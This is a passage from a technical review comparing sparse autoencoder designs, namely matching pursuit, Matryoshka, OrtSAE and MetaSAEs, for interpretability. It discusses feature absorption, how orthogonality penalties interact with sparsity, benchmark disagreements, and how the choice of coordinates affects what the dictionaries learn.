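The study first used artificial data with 20 concepts. Eleven were at the top level, and three of those had three children each. Ordinary and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders avoided it in some runs but made the cosines between siblings negative, unlike those between the true vectors. Matching pursuit recovered both the hierarchy and the angles between siblings when the siblings' cosine was 0 or 0.3, and partly recovered them at 0.6. However, the 20 concepts were in a 20-dimensional space, so there was no superposition.

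In four vision models, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active latents. The latents in its dictionary overlapped more overall than those in the other designs, but the latents active on the same input overlapped less. The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. Matching pursuit and OrtSAE therefore lead to quite different dictionaries, since OrtSAE discourages overlap between any two latents, even if they never fire together, whereas matching pursuit allows it unless both are needed for the same input.

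Later tests on language models and artificial data were less favourable. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* describes autoencoders with 32,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso summarise the outcome as good reconstruction but poor scores on SAEBench. They also reduced the number of dimensions in their artificial dataset, which increases the overlap between its features. Matching pursuit then reconstructed more of the variance but recovered the true features less well, while every other design reconstructed less. Better reconstruction in the vision models is therefore weak evidence of better features. *Tree SAE* adds that neither matching pursuit nor Matryoshka training identifies which latent is the parent of which.

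### Discovered or imposed orthogonality

Sparsity and an orthogonality penalty can conflict. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that an L1 loss can fall when the dictionary gains another vector in a subspace that its existing vectors already span. The combined vector for dogs is an example. The orthogonality penalty discourages such vectors, and the researcher sets the balance between the two terms by choosing γ or λ.

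OrtSAE's penalty only slightly worsens reconstruction. This could be because the model's features were already nearly orthogonal, or equally because many dictionaries reconstruct the activations about as well and the penalty selects one of them. The results of Miller and colleagues make the second explanation harder to dismiss. They report that latents kept the same meanings at every λ while their angles changed, so the angles were not closely tied to the meanings. They also adapted Gemma to the penalised dictionary, so their experiments cannot show what geometry the original model had.

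*From Flat to Hierarchical* provides one clear case of imposed structure. When it raised the true cosine similarity between sibling concepts to 0.9, matching pursuit kept the hierarchy but separated the siblings instead of reproducing their similarity.

The penalties could also prevent related concepts from getting their own latents. "Mammal" and "bird" have a positive cosine in Gemma's vocabulary, and neighbouring days of the week lie close together on a circle. OrtSAE's penalty is zero for perpendicular or opposite vectors, so it would favour four latents along two perpendicular axes over seven overlapping ones, and no day would have its own latent. *MetaSAEs* (2026) criticises OrtSAE for treating all pairs alike and instead penalises decoder vectors that a second autoencoder can rebuild from a few shared parts. This is more selective, but it could still penalise real, related concepts,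 because they also have shared parts.

A fair test would use artificial features with known, unequal angles, and check whether the penalty improves recovery of the features or makes their angles more equal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's current benchmark cannot do this because its features are random directions that they pushed further apart. Results on it also vary with the training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found Matryoshka autoencoders best at recovering features, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found TopK best and Matryoshka worst. *Sanity Checks* recommends comparing every new design with autoencoders whose encoder or decoder stays frozen during training. This baseline would be especially useful here because the directions in a random frozen decoder already have almost no overlap.

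### The effect of Euclidean coordinates

All three methods use the ordinary dot product, so a change of coordinates can change what they learn. In the original coordinates, the French and legal vectors have a cosine of 0.6, and each adds 0.36 to the sum in OrtSAE's penalty if the other is its closest neighbour. In the coordinates that make them perpendicular, they add nothing, although the model behaves the same way.

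With matching pursuit, changing the coordinates changes even the latent values of a fixed dictionary. In the new coordinates, the French contract becomes (1, 2, 0), and the encoder finds the correct values, 2 for legal and 1 for French, in two steps. An ordinary autoencoder has separate encoder vectors that can compensate for the change, but matching pursuit does not.

The strong direction described in *Massive Activations* causes a related problem. If two unit decoder vectors each have a component of 0.3 along it, that adds 0.09 to their cosine, almost as much as the average cosine between nearest neighbours in OrtSAE. The penalty could therefore separate latents because of a component they share with many unrelated latents. Whitening the activations would shrink that component but could amplify noise. A penalty on encoder–decoder products does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and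 it lets related concepts keep overlapping decoder vectors.
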